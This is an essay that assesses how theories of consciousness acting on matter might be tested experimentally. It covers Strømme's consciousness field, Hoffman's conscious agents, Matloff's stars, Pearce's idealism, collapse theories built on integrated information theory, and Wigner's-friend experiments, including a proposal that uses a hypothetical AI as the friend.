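The philosopher Olle Lövgren argues in *Börja med människan, inte kosmos* ("Begin with the human being, not the cosmos", 2026) that terms such as "focused intention" are hopelessly vague and nearly impossible to define well enough for a repeatable experiment. That seems too pessimistic. An experimenter could tell volunteers to concentrate during randomly chosen minutes and compare those minutes with the rest. The instruction would be a crude stand-in for intention, but psychologists often use crude stand-ins.

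The lack of a law linking the field to matter is a much bigger problem. In field theory, one field affects another only through an interaction term in the equations, multiplied by a constant that sets its strength. For electrons and the electromagnetic field, that constant is the electron's charge. forumNordic leaves the interactions between Φ and physical fields to future research. Without that term, nobody can calculate whether an hour of meditation should shift a photon count by one part in a hundred or one part in 10³⁰. And if Φ were an ordinary quantum field that affected electrons strongly enough to matter in a brain, colliders should already have produced its particles.

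It is also unclear why human intention should affect the vacuum at all. In Strømme's theory, universal thought collapses superpositions, and Closer To Truth's *Strømme's Universal Consciousness as Foundational Field* quotes her as saying that this is "not personal intellectual thought". A volunteer concentrating in a laboratory is using personal thought. Lövgren reads the theory as attributing every quantum collapse to universal thought, presumably including collapses in equipment that nobody is concentrating on. If so, universal thought already produces the ordinary Born-rule statistics, and the theory would need a further law to explain why a person's concentration should change them.

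Some of the predicted effects would also occur if physicalism were true. Two people who meditate in one room to the same recording will have similar brain rhythms whichever theory is true, so an experimenter would have to isolate them from each other and from shared sounds. For the cosmic imprints, forumNordic cites a 2016 review by Schwarz and colleagues of oddities astronomers had already noticed in the microwave background. These oddities would support Strømme's theory only if it implied them and not others.

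Strømme suggests that existing studies already point towards an effect of mind on quantum fluctuations, though she grants that critics question their methods and repeatability. Lövgren says mainstream scientists generally regard the works she cites as pseudoscience. This is unfair to at least one of the three he names, Peter Milonni's *The Quantum Vacuum*, a respected textbook, but the book contains no evidence that minds affect the vacuum. Another, a paper by Harold Puthoff, is about where the vacuum's energy comes from.

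In December 2025 Richard Brenner, head of Uppsala's physics and astronomy department, and Maxim Zabzine, the section dean of physics, announced that the department was distancing itself from the article. Their *Statement* also criticised the university's handling of the matter, but it did not discuss the theory's predictions. *AIP Advances* retracted the article the following May. According to Uppsala University's *(Unpublished article) Consciousness as the foundation* (2026), the university noted the retraction on 13 May and took down its interview with Strømme six days later. The university links to the journal's notice but does not repeat the journal's reasons. Nobody had tested the theory between the article's publication and its retraction.

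### Lövgren's dilemma and the defenders' reply

Lövgren asks what Strømme would conclude if experiments contradicted her theory. If she would consider it refuted, he argues, it is already suspect, because no study in a reputable journal has ever observed telepathic or telekinetic effects of the kind it implies. If not, she can defend it only by giving up established scientific standards, and he sees no reason to take it seriously.

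Göran Brusewitz, Tomas Videgård and Adrian Parker answered him in the Swedish magazine *Forskning & Framsteg* in September 2026. Their article, *Strømmes teori om medvetandet är värd att ta på allvar* ("Strømme's theory of consciousness is worth taking seriously"), offers three kinds of evidence. The first, which they call negative evidence, is that brain researchers still can't explain how the brain produces consciousness after decades of work and millions in grants, which they say suggests that the researchers are on the wrong track. The other two are near-death reports and parapsychology, the study of telepathy, precognition and similar claims. They point out that established journals have published parapsychology, including a review of the field by Etzel Cardeña in *American Psychologist*.

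They have a point about the journals, since Lövgren's claim that no reputable journal has carried such findings is too strong. He needs to ask whether the findings hold up. But even solid evidence of telepathy would do little to favor Strømme's theory over its rivals, because an interactionist dualist could accept it too, and so could a physicalist who was willing to add a new force to physics. To set her theory apart, Strømme would have to predict something they did not, such as how telepathy weakens with distance.

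Physicalists' failure so far to explain consciousness has a similar weakness as evidence, because it supports every rival theory equally. Suppose someone thinks physicalists had a 60 percent chance of explaining consciousness by now if physicalism is true, and no chance if it is false. The failure then has a probability of 0.4 if physicalism is true and 1 if any rival is true, so each rival's odds relative to physicalism rise by a factor of 2.5. Strømme's theory gains no more than dualism or Goff's panpsychism, and a theory that began at 1 to 1,000 against physicalism would still be at 1 to 400.

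In *Nära döden-upplevelser ryms inom vanlig vetenskap* ("Near-death experiences fit within ordinary science"), Lövgren (2026) also disputes the premise. He says the past twenty years have produced at least three testable neuroscientific theories of consciousness, whose supporters are now working together on a large project to test them. He thinks the sense of stagnation comes from expecting an immediate answer to why anyone is conscious at all. He expects that answer to come gradually, through work on what consciousness does and how brains implement it.

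A null result can lower a theory's odds a lot or a little, so scientists don't have to choose, as his dilemma assumes, between dropping a theory after one failure and never dropping it. How much the odds fall depends on how probable the theory made a positive result. The photon theorist committed herself to a δ of 0.01, so her theory lost almost all of its probability when the result was null. Strømme has not said how probable or how large any of her effects is, so a null result would lower the odds of her theory very little, even if she sincerely promised to respect the evidence.

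Lövgren complains that Strømme's theory explains almost nothing. He lists questions that consciousness researchers work on, such as which animals are conscious, whether people can perceive things unconsciously and which brain areas are involved in experience, and says the theory settles none of them. Each answer would have given experimenters something to check.

### Hoffman's conscious agents

Few idealists have developed their theory as mathematically as the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman. He thinks the underlying reality is a network of interacting conscious agents. Space, time and particles, in his view, are like icons on a computer screen, useful to the creatures that see them but unlike the network behind them.

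Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash defined these agents in *Objects of Consciousness* (2014). An agent has six components:

C = (X, G, P, D, A, N)

X is the set of experiences the agent can have and G is the set of actions it can take. P, D and A are tables of probabilities (Markov kernels). P (perception) gives the probability of each experience for each state of the world, D (decision) gives the probability of each action for each experience, and A (action) gives the probability of each new state of the world for each action. N counts the agent's experiences. The "world" in this definition can consist of other agents.

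An agent might have two experiences, red and green, and two actions, stop and go. When it experiences red, it stops with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. Stopping puts the world in a state that causes red with probability 0.8, and going puts it in a state that causes red with probability 0.3. The probability that red follows red is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.75.

Hoffman's definition is mathematically sound, but a thermostat also fits it. X can be the thermostat's temperature readings, G the actions of switching the heating on and off, and N the number of readings so far. Like Peano's axioms, the definition doesn't specify what its terms refer to. Hoffman calls the elements of X experiences, but a physicalist can use the same probability tables and call those elements something else.

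To connect agents to physics, Hoffman and Prakash showed that certain functions describing the long-run behaviour of interacting agents have the same form as the quantum wave function of a free particle, which is a particle with no forces acting on it. The match is real but not very surprising. Any process that cycles through d states in order, such as the seven days of the week, has natural patterns of the form e^(2πikn/d), where n is the step and k is a whole number, and a free particle's wave has the same repeating form. Hoffman and Prakash did not calculate a quantity such as the electron's mass from facts about agents, which they would have had to do to turn the resemblance into a prediction.

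*Fusions of Consciousness* (2023), by Hoffman, Prakash and the philosopher Robert Prentner, makes a different connection, to particle scattering. Nima Arkani-Hamed and other physicists had used decorated permutations to label the building blocks of collision amplitudes in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. A decorated permutation is a reordering of a list in which each item that stays in place carries one of two marks. Hoffman and his colleagues proposed a rule for turning a network of agents into a decorated permutation, and suggested that particle collisions are what the agents' interactions look like from within space and time.

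The rule discards nearly all the information about the agents. A network with three states has six transition probabilities that can each vary continuously, but there are only 16 decorated permutations of three items, so infinitely many networks must share a permutation. Once physicists have the permutation, they calculate the amplitude with their existing method and get the same number they would have got without the agents.

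Neither paper derives a measured quantity that standard physics does not already give. Hoffman has named a sensible target, the way a proton's momentum is divided among the quarks and gluons inside it, which physicists have measured in detail. If a simple network of agents produced that distribution without dozens of adjustable numbers, physicists would have good reason to be interested, though they would still want to know what consciousness added to the model. Failure might not count for much against the theory, because Hoffman has already linked agents to particles in two different ways and can look for a third if the second does not work.

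### Matloff's wandering stars

Gregory Matloff, a physicist at New York City College of Technology, uses existing astronomical measurements. In *Can Panpsychism Become an Observational Science?* (2016), he takes up the novelist Olaf Stapledon's idea that stars are conscious and choose some of their own movements. His evidence is Parenago's discontinuity, a difference in motion between hotter and cooler stars near the Sun. As he describes it, stars cooler than about the Sun's temperature circle the centre of the Milky Way somewhat faster than hotter ones. Signs of simple molecules also begin to appear in starlight at about that temperature. Matloff suggests that a universal field of proto-consciousness acts on matter through molecular bonds, so only stars cool enough to have molecules can steer.

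He therefore uses the molecular lines in a star's spectrum, which any observatory can record, as a stand-in for its mind. He also suggests that a star might change course by firing a jet of gas in one direction, as some young stars do, or by exerting a very weak psychokinetic force on itself.

Conservation of momentum lets us check whether jets could change a star's speed enough. To change its speed by 10 kilometres per second, a star must eject about 2.5 percent of its mass as gas moving at 400 kilometres per second. The Sun loses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its mass each year in the solar wind, or about 0.01 percent over its 4.6 billion years at the present rate. If all of that gas had left in the same direction, it would have changed the Sun's speed by about 0.04 kilometres per second. The psychokinetic force can't be checked this way because Matloff doesn't specify its strength.

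Astronomers conventionally explain the discontinuity by the stars' ages. Hot blue stars burn out quickly, so all the ones in the sky are young. Stars cooler than the discontinuity live longer than the disc of the Milky Way has existed, so they come in all ages. As stars orbit, the gravity of giant gas clouds and spiral arms gradually makes their motions more irregular. The average age of a group of stars, and so the scatter in their speeds, should therefore rise from blue to red until the point where stars live as long as the disc has existed, and then level off. Walter Dehnen and James Binney found this pattern in 1998 in data from the Hipparcos satellite. Older groups also circle the galaxy slightly more slowly on average, so it is doubtful that the cooler stars are faster in the sense Matloff needs.

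Matloff proposed a test using the newer Gaia satellite. Hipparcos had covered only the Sun's neighbourhood, where a passing spiral arm might have produced the discontinuity. He argued that if Gaia found the discontinuity throughout the galaxy, local explanations would fail and the case for volition would be stronger. A galaxy-wide pattern would count against a local spiral arm, but the conventional account also implies such a pattern, because gas clouds and spiral arms alter the motions of stars throughout the disc.

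A better test is to compare stars of the same colour but different ages. If molecules let stars steer, age should make no difference, but if stirring is responsible, older stars should have more scattered speeds. Surveys of Sun-like stars have found that the older ones do.

### Pearce's interference experiment

The British philosopher David Pearce calls his view physicalistic idealism. He thinks the equations of physics leave nothing out and that what they describe is experience. In the terms used here, he is an idealist who doesn't change the physics, so it is surprising that he also proposes an experiment.

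In *Does physicalism entail monistic idealism?*, Pearce tries to solve the binding problem. When someone watches a red ball roll past, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and motion, yet the person sees a single ball. Pearce suggests that the neurons are in a superposition, which unites their tiny experiences into one. He proposes to use molecular matter-wave interferometry to look for this superposition in networks of neurons grown in a dish.

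A matter-wave interferometer does with molecules what the half-silvered mirrors did with a photon. Physicists have done this with clusters of several thousand atoms in a vacuum. A neuron has roughly 10¹⁴ atoms and needs warm salt water, so nobody could send a working network of neurons through such a machine. An experimenter would need some other way to reveal interference in living tissue.

In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would decohere in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. Most scientists conclude that such superpositions play no part in thinking. Pearce accepts that they are extremely brief, but he thinks experience is made of them and expects their interference to match the structure of what the person perceives.

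Pearce expects standard quantum theory to hold. If collapse never happens, its usual equations imply that neurons enter superpositions all the time. He rejects the common assumption that these superpositions are just noise as far as the mind is concerned. A well-designed experiment could therefore test his view against that of most neuroscientists, and he accepts that finding only noise would refute his conjecture. The experimenter would first have to show that the apparatus could detect interference lasting only 10⁻²⁰ seconds, because otherwise a null result would not count against the conjecture.

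A positive result would not favour idealism over physicalism. A physicalist could agree that superpositions bind perceptions together and add that the superpositions are physical. She would calculate the same interference from the same equations, so the result would be equally likely on her view and Pearce's. Pearce would also need a rule, set before the experiment, for deriving the expected interference pattern from an experience. Neurons in a dish can't report seeing a ball, so without that rule nobody would know what counts as a match.

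The table scores the four proposals as they stand.

| Proposal | Measurable stand-in | Link to something physical | Size of effect | Differs from rival | Consequence of null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strømme's consciousness field | Partly: brain rhythms, instructions to concentrate | No interaction term | No | Partly: anomalies of unstated form | No |
| Hoffman's conscious agents | No | Partly: a rule from agents to permutations | No | No | No |
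| Matloff's stars | Yes: molecules in the spectrum | Partly: jets or an unspecified force | No | Not in the galaxy-wide test he proposed | Partly: a purely local pattern would count against him |
| Pearce's physicalistic idealism | Partly: no rule from experience to pattern | Yes: superpositions of neurons | No | From common views of the brain, but not from quantum theory | Yes, if the apparatus is sensitive enough |

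## How could a theory in which consciousness collapses quantum states be tested?

The theory that consciousness collapses quantum states does not require panpsychism or idealism, but it is closer to a usable experiment than any other account of mind acting on matter. Its supporters can describe a situation in which they expect a different result than most quantum physicists do, and since 2021 they have had an equation to go with it.

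### From von Neumann to Wigner

The mathematician John von Neumann set out the problem in 1932. Suppose a photon is in a superposition of two paths and a detector measures which one it took. The detector is made of atoms, so quantum theory applies to it too, and according to the usual equations it enters a superposition of registering "left" and registering "right". The same happens to a camera filming the detector, to the eye of someone watching the film and to the nerves behind the eye. Nobody ever sees a superposition, so it has to end somewhere along this chain.

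In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021), Chalmers and McQueen read von Neumann as neutral about whether a device or a mind causes collapse. Fritz London and Edmond Bauer attributed it to the mind in 1939. The physicist Eugene Wigner gave the best-known argument for this view in 1961. He imagined a friend measuring a quantum object in a closed laboratory and later, when asked, telling him the result. If quantum theory applies to the friend, the friend was in a superposition of two experiences until Wigner asked. Wigner found this absurd because it put his friend in a "state of suspended animation". He concluded that conscious beings do not obey the ordinary quantum equations.

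The philosopher David Albert objected in 1992 that the idea that consciousness causes collapse isn't a physical theory. If consciousness changes how matter moves, physicists need to know exactly which things are conscious, and the everyday word "conscious" is too vague to settle that. Others objected that the idea leads to dualism. Chalmers and McQueen try to answer Albert by using a mathematical theory of consciousness. They explore the idea without endorsing it, and both have more sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation.

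### Why the simplest version fails

The simplest way to make Wigner's idea precise is to say that consciousness can never be in a superposition. Whenever a person would enter a superposition of two experiences under the ordinary quantum equations, their brain collapses into a state corresponding to one of them, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Everything entangled with the brain, and so sharing a joint quantum state with it, collapses too.

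Chalmers and McQueen think a known piece of quantum physics, the quantum Zeno effect, refutes this version. Picture a sleeper whose brain has only two relevant states, asleep and awake. Under the ordinary equations a system can't jump from one such state to the other. It has to pass through superpositions of them:

state at time t = cos(πt/2T) |asleep⟩ + sin(πt/2T) |awake⟩

The sleeper is fully asleep at time 0 and fully awake at time T. Physicists call this change a half-turn because they draw the two states as opposite points on a sphere.

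Now suppose something measures whether the sleeper is awake, N times at equal intervals. At the first measurement the amplitude for "asleep" is cos(π/2N), so the probability of finding the sleeper asleep is cos²(π/2N). If that is the result, the brain collapses back to its starting state and the next interval begins from scratch. The probability that every measurement finds the sleeper asleep is therefore

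P = [cos²(π/2N)]ᴺ

- For N = 1, this is cos²(90°), which is 0. The sleeper wakes on schedule.
- For N = 10, it is 0.9755 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.78.
- For N = 100, it is about 0.976.

More frequent measurements make the sleeper less likely to wake because the chance of waking during a short interval is roughly proportional to the square of its length. If the intervals are a tenth as long, the chance of waking in each is about a hundredth as large, but there are only ten times as many intervals, so the total chance falls to about a tenth. As measurements become more frequent, the chance of waking at all approaches zero. Physicists observed the same effect of frequent measurement in trapped beryllium ions in 1990.

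The simplest theory, in which a law forbids superpositions of consciousness, has the same mathematical effect as measuring consciousness continuously. Continuous measurement prevents a quantum state from changing, so nobody who fell asleep could ever wake up, and if the early universe contained no consciousness, none could ever have appeared. People do wake up, which shows without a laboratory experiment that this theory is false.

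### The revised theory

Chalmers and McQueen avoid this problem by allowing superpositions of consciousness but making them unstable, so that they collapse after a while. If the collapse is about as strong as 100 measurements per half-turn, the sleeper has only a 2.4 percent chance of waking during the first half-turn, but about a 92 percent chance of having woken after 100 half-turns. Chalmers and McQueen give a similar account of how the universe became conscious. For a very long time it is unconscious, and whenever a small amplitude for consciousness appears, the universe almost always collapses back to an unconscious state. Eventually one of these collapses leaves it conscious.

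The collapse can't be too slow either, or people would spend noticeable periods in a superposition of seeing a pointer on the left and seeing it on the right. Chalmers and McQueen leave open whether any rate meets both requirements.

The theory also has to allow conscious experiences to be in superposition, at least briefly, which Wigner called absurd. A superposition of seeing a ball in two places might be a kind of experience that nobody can notice or describe, or the person might have both experiences without any experience of having them together. Either way, it would differ from double vision, which is a single ordinary experience that people can report. Chalmers and McQueen consider such superpositions a significant drawback of the theory.

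The theory also needs a measure of how different two experiences are, so that superpositions of very different experiences collapse quickly. Chalmers and McQueen take theirs from IIT. Φ, IIT's measure of the amount of consciousness, wouldn't work because it can be the same for different experiences. If someone in a dark room looks at a screen that is in a superposition of green and blue, seeing green and seeing blue presumably involve the same Φ. Nothing would then trigger a collapse, and the viewer would stay in a superposition of seeing green and seeing blue.

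They therefore use what they call the Q-shape (short for "qualia shape"), which in IIT represents both what an experience is like and how much of it there is. The simplest example is a dyad, two units A and B, each either 0 or 1, that swap states at every step. If A is 1, B will be 1 at the next step, and if A is 0, B will be 0. The system's possible futures therefore depend on A's present state, and so do its possible pasts. The Q-shape lists such facts for every part of the system, weighted by how much each part contributes. The dyad has a Φ of 1 in both state (1,0) and state (0,0), but its Q-shape differs between them.

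They adapt their account of collapse from a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, in which superpositions of different arrangements of mass gradually collapse. Pearle compared the process to two gamblers, one with $60 and one with $40, who bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one of them is broke. The first gambler ends up with everything 60 percent of the time. Similarly, the squared amplitudes in a superposition fluctuate at random until one reaches 1, and each one's chance of reaching 1 equals its initial value, as the Born rule requires.

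With a single collapsing quantity A, the equation is

dψ = [−(i/ħ)H dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ

Here ψ is the quantum state and dψ is its change over a short time dt. The first term is the ordinary quantum evolution, where H represents the system's energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The other two terms produce the collapse. A assigns a number to each definite experience, ⟨A⟩ is the average of those numbers in the present state, dW is a random push like the toss of the coin, and λ sets the overall speed of the collapse. If the person is having one definite experience, A equals its average and the last two terms are zero, leaving only ordinary quantum evolution.

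If the two experiences in a superposition have the numbers a₁ and a₂, interference between them fades as e^(−λ(a₁ − a₂)²t/2). If λ is 2 per second, 37 percent of the interference is left after one second for experiences one unit apart, and about 0.01 percent for experiences three units apart. The full theory replaces A with a large set of quantities that together describe the Q-shape.

An earlier proposal by Kremnizer and Ranchin, *Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse* (2014), lets a quantum version of Φ control how fast a system's position collapses. Chalmers and McQueen object that only the amount of consciousness would then have any effect, so whether someone sees green or blue would make no difference to the collapse.

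Chalmers and McQueen give experimenters more of what they need than Strømme or Hoffman do. The Q-shape is a measurable stand-in for experience, at least in small systems, and the equation links it to matter. They also predict a loss of interference that standard quantum theory does not, but they do not give a value for λ. A well-designed experiment could refute a version of the theory in which collapse is fast, though a supporter can always answer a null result by making λ smaller.

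### Have experiments already refuted the idea?

The neuroscientists Yu and Nikolić argued in *Quantum mechanics needs no consciousness (and the other way around)* (2010) that the theory could be tested with a version of the double-slit experiment. A laser sends photons through two slits, and a crystal behind the slits turns each photon into an entangled pair. One photon of the pair, the signal, goes to a movable detector where interference stripes might appear. The other, the idler, goes off in a direction that reveals which slit the original photon came through.

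Yu and Nikolić reasoned that if consciousness alone causes collapse, stripes should appear as long as nobody is aware of which slit the photon went through. In earlier experiments of this type, physicists had found no stripes whenever information about the slit existed, even if nobody tried to read it or only a single atom stored it. Yu and Nikolić concluded that the photons had collapsed without anyone being conscious of the result. They also proposed sending the idler photon into the eye of a person too distracted to notice it, and expected no stripes there either.

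But the idler carries a record of the signal photon's path, so decoherence alone removes the stripes, whether or not anything has collapsed. Their absence is therefore no evidence of collapse (the likelihood ratio is 1). Yu and Nikolić partly recognized this when they asked whether their argument was circular, since standard quantum theory already predicts the missing stripes whatever the observer is doing.

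de Barros and Oas (2016), in *Can we Falsify the Consciousness-Causes-Collapse Hypothesis in Quantum Mechanics?*, worked out the details. To get stripes, an experimenter first has to recombine the idler's two paths so that nobody can tell which slit was involved. The idler then reaches one of two detectors, and the experimenter sorts the signal photons accordingly. Apart from a broad hump that both groups share, one group has a pattern proportional to cos²(βx) and the other a pattern proportional to sin²(βx), where x is the position and β depends on the apparatus. Since cos² + sin² = 1, the stripes vanish when the groups are added together. A person whose eye replaced the idler detectors would have to notice each photon and keep a record of it, or nobody could do the sorting. The distracted observer could not do this.

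De Barros and Oas argue that a real test has to check whether a system that includes the conscious being can show interference. Their example is a cockroach trained to move its left antenna when a photon enters its left eye and its right antenna when one enters its right eye. They assume for the sake of argument that cockroaches are conscious. The animal sits in a sealed box, and each movement makes a device release a new photon from the matching side. The experimenter sends in a photon in a superposition of left and right. If the cockroach does not cause collapse, the outgoing photon can also be in a superposition. If it does, the photon comes out on one side or the other and shows no interference.

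For this to work, the cockroach and everything in the box must return to exactly the same state whichever eye the photon entered. Otherwise the animal's body carries a record of the path, and the interference disappears whether or not consciousness causes collapse. Restoring only the parts involved in seeing and responding would still mean controlling about 10²⁰ atoms. Cooling the animal to near absolute zero would make them easier to control, but a frozen cockroach doesn't move its antennae and presumably isn't conscious. A warm one constantly exchanges heat with its surroundings, so its outgoing photons would look the same under either theory. De Barros and Oas conclude that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable for all practical purposes.

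They are right about Yu and Nikolić, and their conclusion is hard to reject for animals. But it assumes that only warm living things are conscious, and they acknowledge that panpsychists would disagree. Chalmers and McQueen point out that some panpsychist versions of the theory are easy to test. If an electron's position were part of its experience and any superposition of experiences collapsed quickly, ordinary interference experiments would show no interference. They do show it, and in 2019 physicists observed it in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. A panpsychist can still hold that the collapse is very slow in small systems, or that consciousness causes no collapse at all.

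### Testing very small conscious systems

According to IIT, even a very simple device can be slightly conscious if it is wired the right way. The combination of IIT and fast collapse is therefore unusually easy to test. An experimenter only needs to put a small circuit into a superposition of two Q-shapes and check whether interference survives.

One candidate was the Fredkin gate, a circuit that swaps two bits if a third bit is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. In 2016 physicists built a quantum version and put it into a superposition of swapping and not swapping. Chalmers and McQueen don't count this as a test, because signals in the gate only travel forwards and IIT normally requires feedback for Φ to be above zero. They suggest instead using trapped ions that pass their quantum states back and forth.

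*Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller, 2023) describes an even simpler device, Schrödinger's dyad. Two photons travel through two optical cables that feed into each other, so the photons swap places at every step. Horizontal polarisation counts as 0 and vertical as 1. The experimenter makes one photon horizontal and the other diagonal, which is an equal superposition of horizontal and vertical. This puts the dyad in a superposition of two states with different Q-shapes.

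The experimenter could look for collapse by letting the photons circulate and then sending the second one through a diagonal filter. It always gets through if there was no collapse, but only half the time if there was. Physicists routinely use polarised photons to carry quantum information, so almost all of them would expect it to get through every time. Chalmers and McQueen themselves say it would be foolhardy to bet against larger and larger superpositions in quantum computers.

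It is less clear how much such a result would refute. If the photons are the units, each keeps its own polarisation independently of the other, so Φ is zero. McQueen and colleagues get a conscious dyad only by treating the two places in the cables as the units. They defend this choice with IIT's principle that the right description is the one with the most Φ. They used the 2014 version of IIT. In the latest version, all four states of the dyad have the same structure and therefore the same experience, so a supporter of that version would expect no collapse. Others could say that consciousness requires some minimum amount of Φ. Each of these replies protects the general idea, but a supporter who gives one has to say which slightly larger circuit would count.

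McQueen and colleagues also found a problem with the collapse equation. The dyad's four states are related like the corners of a square. Neighbours such as (0,0) and (0,1) differ in one unit and have fairly similar Q-shapes, while opposite corners such as (0,1) and (1,0) have very different ones. Superpositions of opposite corners should therefore collapse fastest. But with only one quantity A, each state gets a single number. The two neighbours of the state with the lowest number should be equally far above it, so they must have the same number. Those neighbours are opposite corners, so a superposition that should collapse fastest would never collapse.

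The solution is to use more quantities, and the number needed grows quickly. A general model of the dyad needs 27, and a model of three units with three states each needs 385. In the latest version of IIT, a model needs at least one quantity for each "relation" in the system's structure, and one five-unit example has more than 13,000.

A large number of quantities doesn't by itself rule out a theory. Pearle's theory has one for every point in space, but a simple rule generates them all. Testing is difficult in practice because experimenters would have to distinguish collapse from ordinary decoherence, and for that they need predicted rates. Q-shapes are already very difficult to calculate for systems of modest size. If only large systems collapse fast enough to notice, nobody may be able to work out what the theory predicts for them.

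### Wigner's friend as an experiment

The alternative is to test something that more obviously thinks. Physicists have turned Wigner's story into an experiment by giving the friend one half of an entangled pair.

In the simplest arrangement, Charlie, the friend, sits in a sealed laboratory and measures one of two particles. Bob has the other, far away. Outside the laboratory, Alice chooses between two options in each run. She can ask Charlie what he saw and record it as her own result, or she can reverse everything that happened in the laboratory, including Charlie's memory of it, and then measure his particle herself in a different way. Bob also chooses between two measurements. Every result is +1 or −1.

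Write A₁ for Alice's result when she asks Charlie, A₂ for her result when she reverses him, and B₁ and B₂ for Bob's two measurements. ⟨A₁B₁⟩ is the average of Alice's result multiplied by Bob's over many runs. The experimenters calculate

S = −⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ − 2

Suppose all four results had definite values in each run, whether or not anyone obtained them. The first four terms would then equal A₁(B₂ − B₁) − A₂(B₁ + B₂). If B₁ and B₂ are the same, the first part is zero, and if they are opposite, the second part is zero. The other part is 2 or −2, so S could never be above zero.

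Bong and colleagues derived limits of this kind from weaker assumptions in *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2019). They assumed that what Charlie saw is a single fact for everybody, that choices made in one place don't affect distant results, and that experimenters choose freely. They called these assumptions together "Local Friendliness". If quantum theory applies to Charlie, S can reach 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83, which exceeds the limit, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

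If Charlie's consciousness causes collapse, S should be √2 − 2, or about −0.59, at the measurement angles that otherwise give 0.83. The two terms in which Alice asks Charlie are unaffected and add up to √2. But once Charlie has collapsed the pair, undoing his measurement does not restore the superposition, so Alice's result in the other two terms is random and unrelated to Bob's, and those terms average zero. A perfect experiment would therefore clearly distinguish the two theories.

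Bong and colleagues did the experiment with a photon's path as the friend, and the results exceeded the limits set by Local Friendliness. Few people think a photon's path observes anything, so Local Friendliness can survive if the path doesn't count as an observer. A human friend would make the test more convincing, but the experiment requires reversing the friend's observation, and nobody can do that with a human.

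### An AI as the friend

Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, propose using an artificial intelligence, QUALL-E, as the friend. QUALL-E is an imaginary program of human-level intelligence that runs on a quantum computer. It receives a bit from the measured particle, thinks about its value and sends Alice a message. A quantum computer can in principle run any of its computations backwards, so Alice can undo all of this.

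They replace the vague term "observer" with four assumptions about thoughts and agency:

- Local Agency: a freely made choice is correlated only with relevant events that a light signal from it could reach.
- Physical Supervenience: every thought depends on a physical process in a definite region, such as a brain or processor.
- Ego Absolutism: my own communicable thoughts are real without qualification, and not just relative to some observer or world.
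- Friendliness: if someone else shows intelligence at least equal to mine, the thoughts they communicate are as real as mine.

Wiseman and colleagues prove that these four assumptions cannot all be true if human-level AI can run on a digital computer and large, fast, universal quantum computers are possible. People who think consciousness or thought causes collapse can keep all four by denying that the required quantum computer is possible. In their view, the quantum state of a machine running QUALL-E would collapse whenever the machine had a thought.

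Wiseman and colleagues refer to thoughts rather than consciousness to avoid arguments over what consciousness is. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, doubts that this works. He suggests that their reasons for Friendliness hold only if the friend is conscious, and adds that the theorem needs a further assumption about how many thinkers exist at each stage of the experiment.

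Kent's worry about the wording is decisive for testing whether consciousness causes collapse. If S came out at 0.83 with QUALL-E as the friend, the result would indicate that thinking does not cause collapse, but a follower of Wigner could reply that QUALL-E thinks without feeling anything. They could cite IIT, according to which a computer's consciousness depends on its physical wiring and not on its program. Chalmers and McQueen similarly point out that if a human brain simulated on a quantum computer did not collapse, some biological feature missing from the simulation might still cause collapse in real brains.

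### How close is the experiment?

In *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024), Zeng, Labib and Russo cite Wiseman and colleagues' estimate that QUALL-E would need about 10¹⁹ logical qubits and a sequence of 10¹⁴ operations. A qubit is the quantum version of a bit, and a logical qubit is one protected from errors, which usually takes many physical qubits. The IBM processor in the latest experiments has 156 physical qubits.

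Alice and Bob must also be far enough apart that no signal can pass between them during the relevant steps. For a friend who thinks at about human speed, NASA's *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024) sets the minimum at the distance from the Earth to the Moon, which light crosses in about 1.3 seconds. A slower computer would need a longer distance. A computer running a billion operations a second would take about 28 hours to complete a sequence of 10¹⁴, so the Moon would be much too close.

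*Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of the field, describes the experiment as science fiction for the foreseeable future. AI has advanced much faster than quantum hardware since Wiseman and colleagues made their proposal, so the difficulty is now almost entirely with the quantum computer.

Meanwhile, researchers can start with simpler friends and gradually make them more sophisticated. Zeng, Labib and Russo were the first to break the limit with friends larger than one qubit. In *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) then built friends that act on what they observe. Their simplest agent records a measurement result and flips a switch if the result is 1. Their most complex agent measures a particle, remembers the result and bets on the outcome of a second measurement. Quantum theory gives a winning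 chance of ¼ after one result and ¾ after the other, and the agent stakes ¼ or ¾ to match.

On the IBM machine, S was 0.465 for the switch-flipping agent and 0.306 for the betting agent, with uncertainties of about 0.01. Both are well above zero, whereas a complete collapse would give −0.59. If the agents count as observers, these results mean that Local Friendliness is false, unless a loophole explains them. For instance, Alice's and Bob's qubits should have been about 1.8 kilometres apart but were on the same chip, which also generated their choices.

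S did fall as the agents became more complex, which is roughly what a supporter of gradual collapse might hope to see. But the more complex agents also needed more operations, and every operation adds noise. Laux and Cavalcanti's simulations of the noise predicted values of about 0.66 to 0.68 for all the agents, so their noise model was clearly incomplete. They think ordinary hardware faults can explain the discrepancy, though their data can't rule out a further effect of complexity. Hardware faults are much more likely, because nobody has a good reason to think these circuits of a few qubits are conscious.

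A better test for collapse would compare two circuits with the same number of qubits and operations and the same running time, one with a high Φ and one with a Φ of zero. If interference consistently faded faster in the high-Φ circuit on different kinds of hardware, noise would no longer be a plausible explanation. The comparison would also help rule out theories in which gravity or mass causes collapse, because the two circuits could have the same mass in the same arrangement.

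### What a positive result would favour

If the comparison came out that way, physicists would have to change quantum theory, and the result would be strong evidence against the many-worlds interpretation. It is much less clear which views philosophers would have to change.

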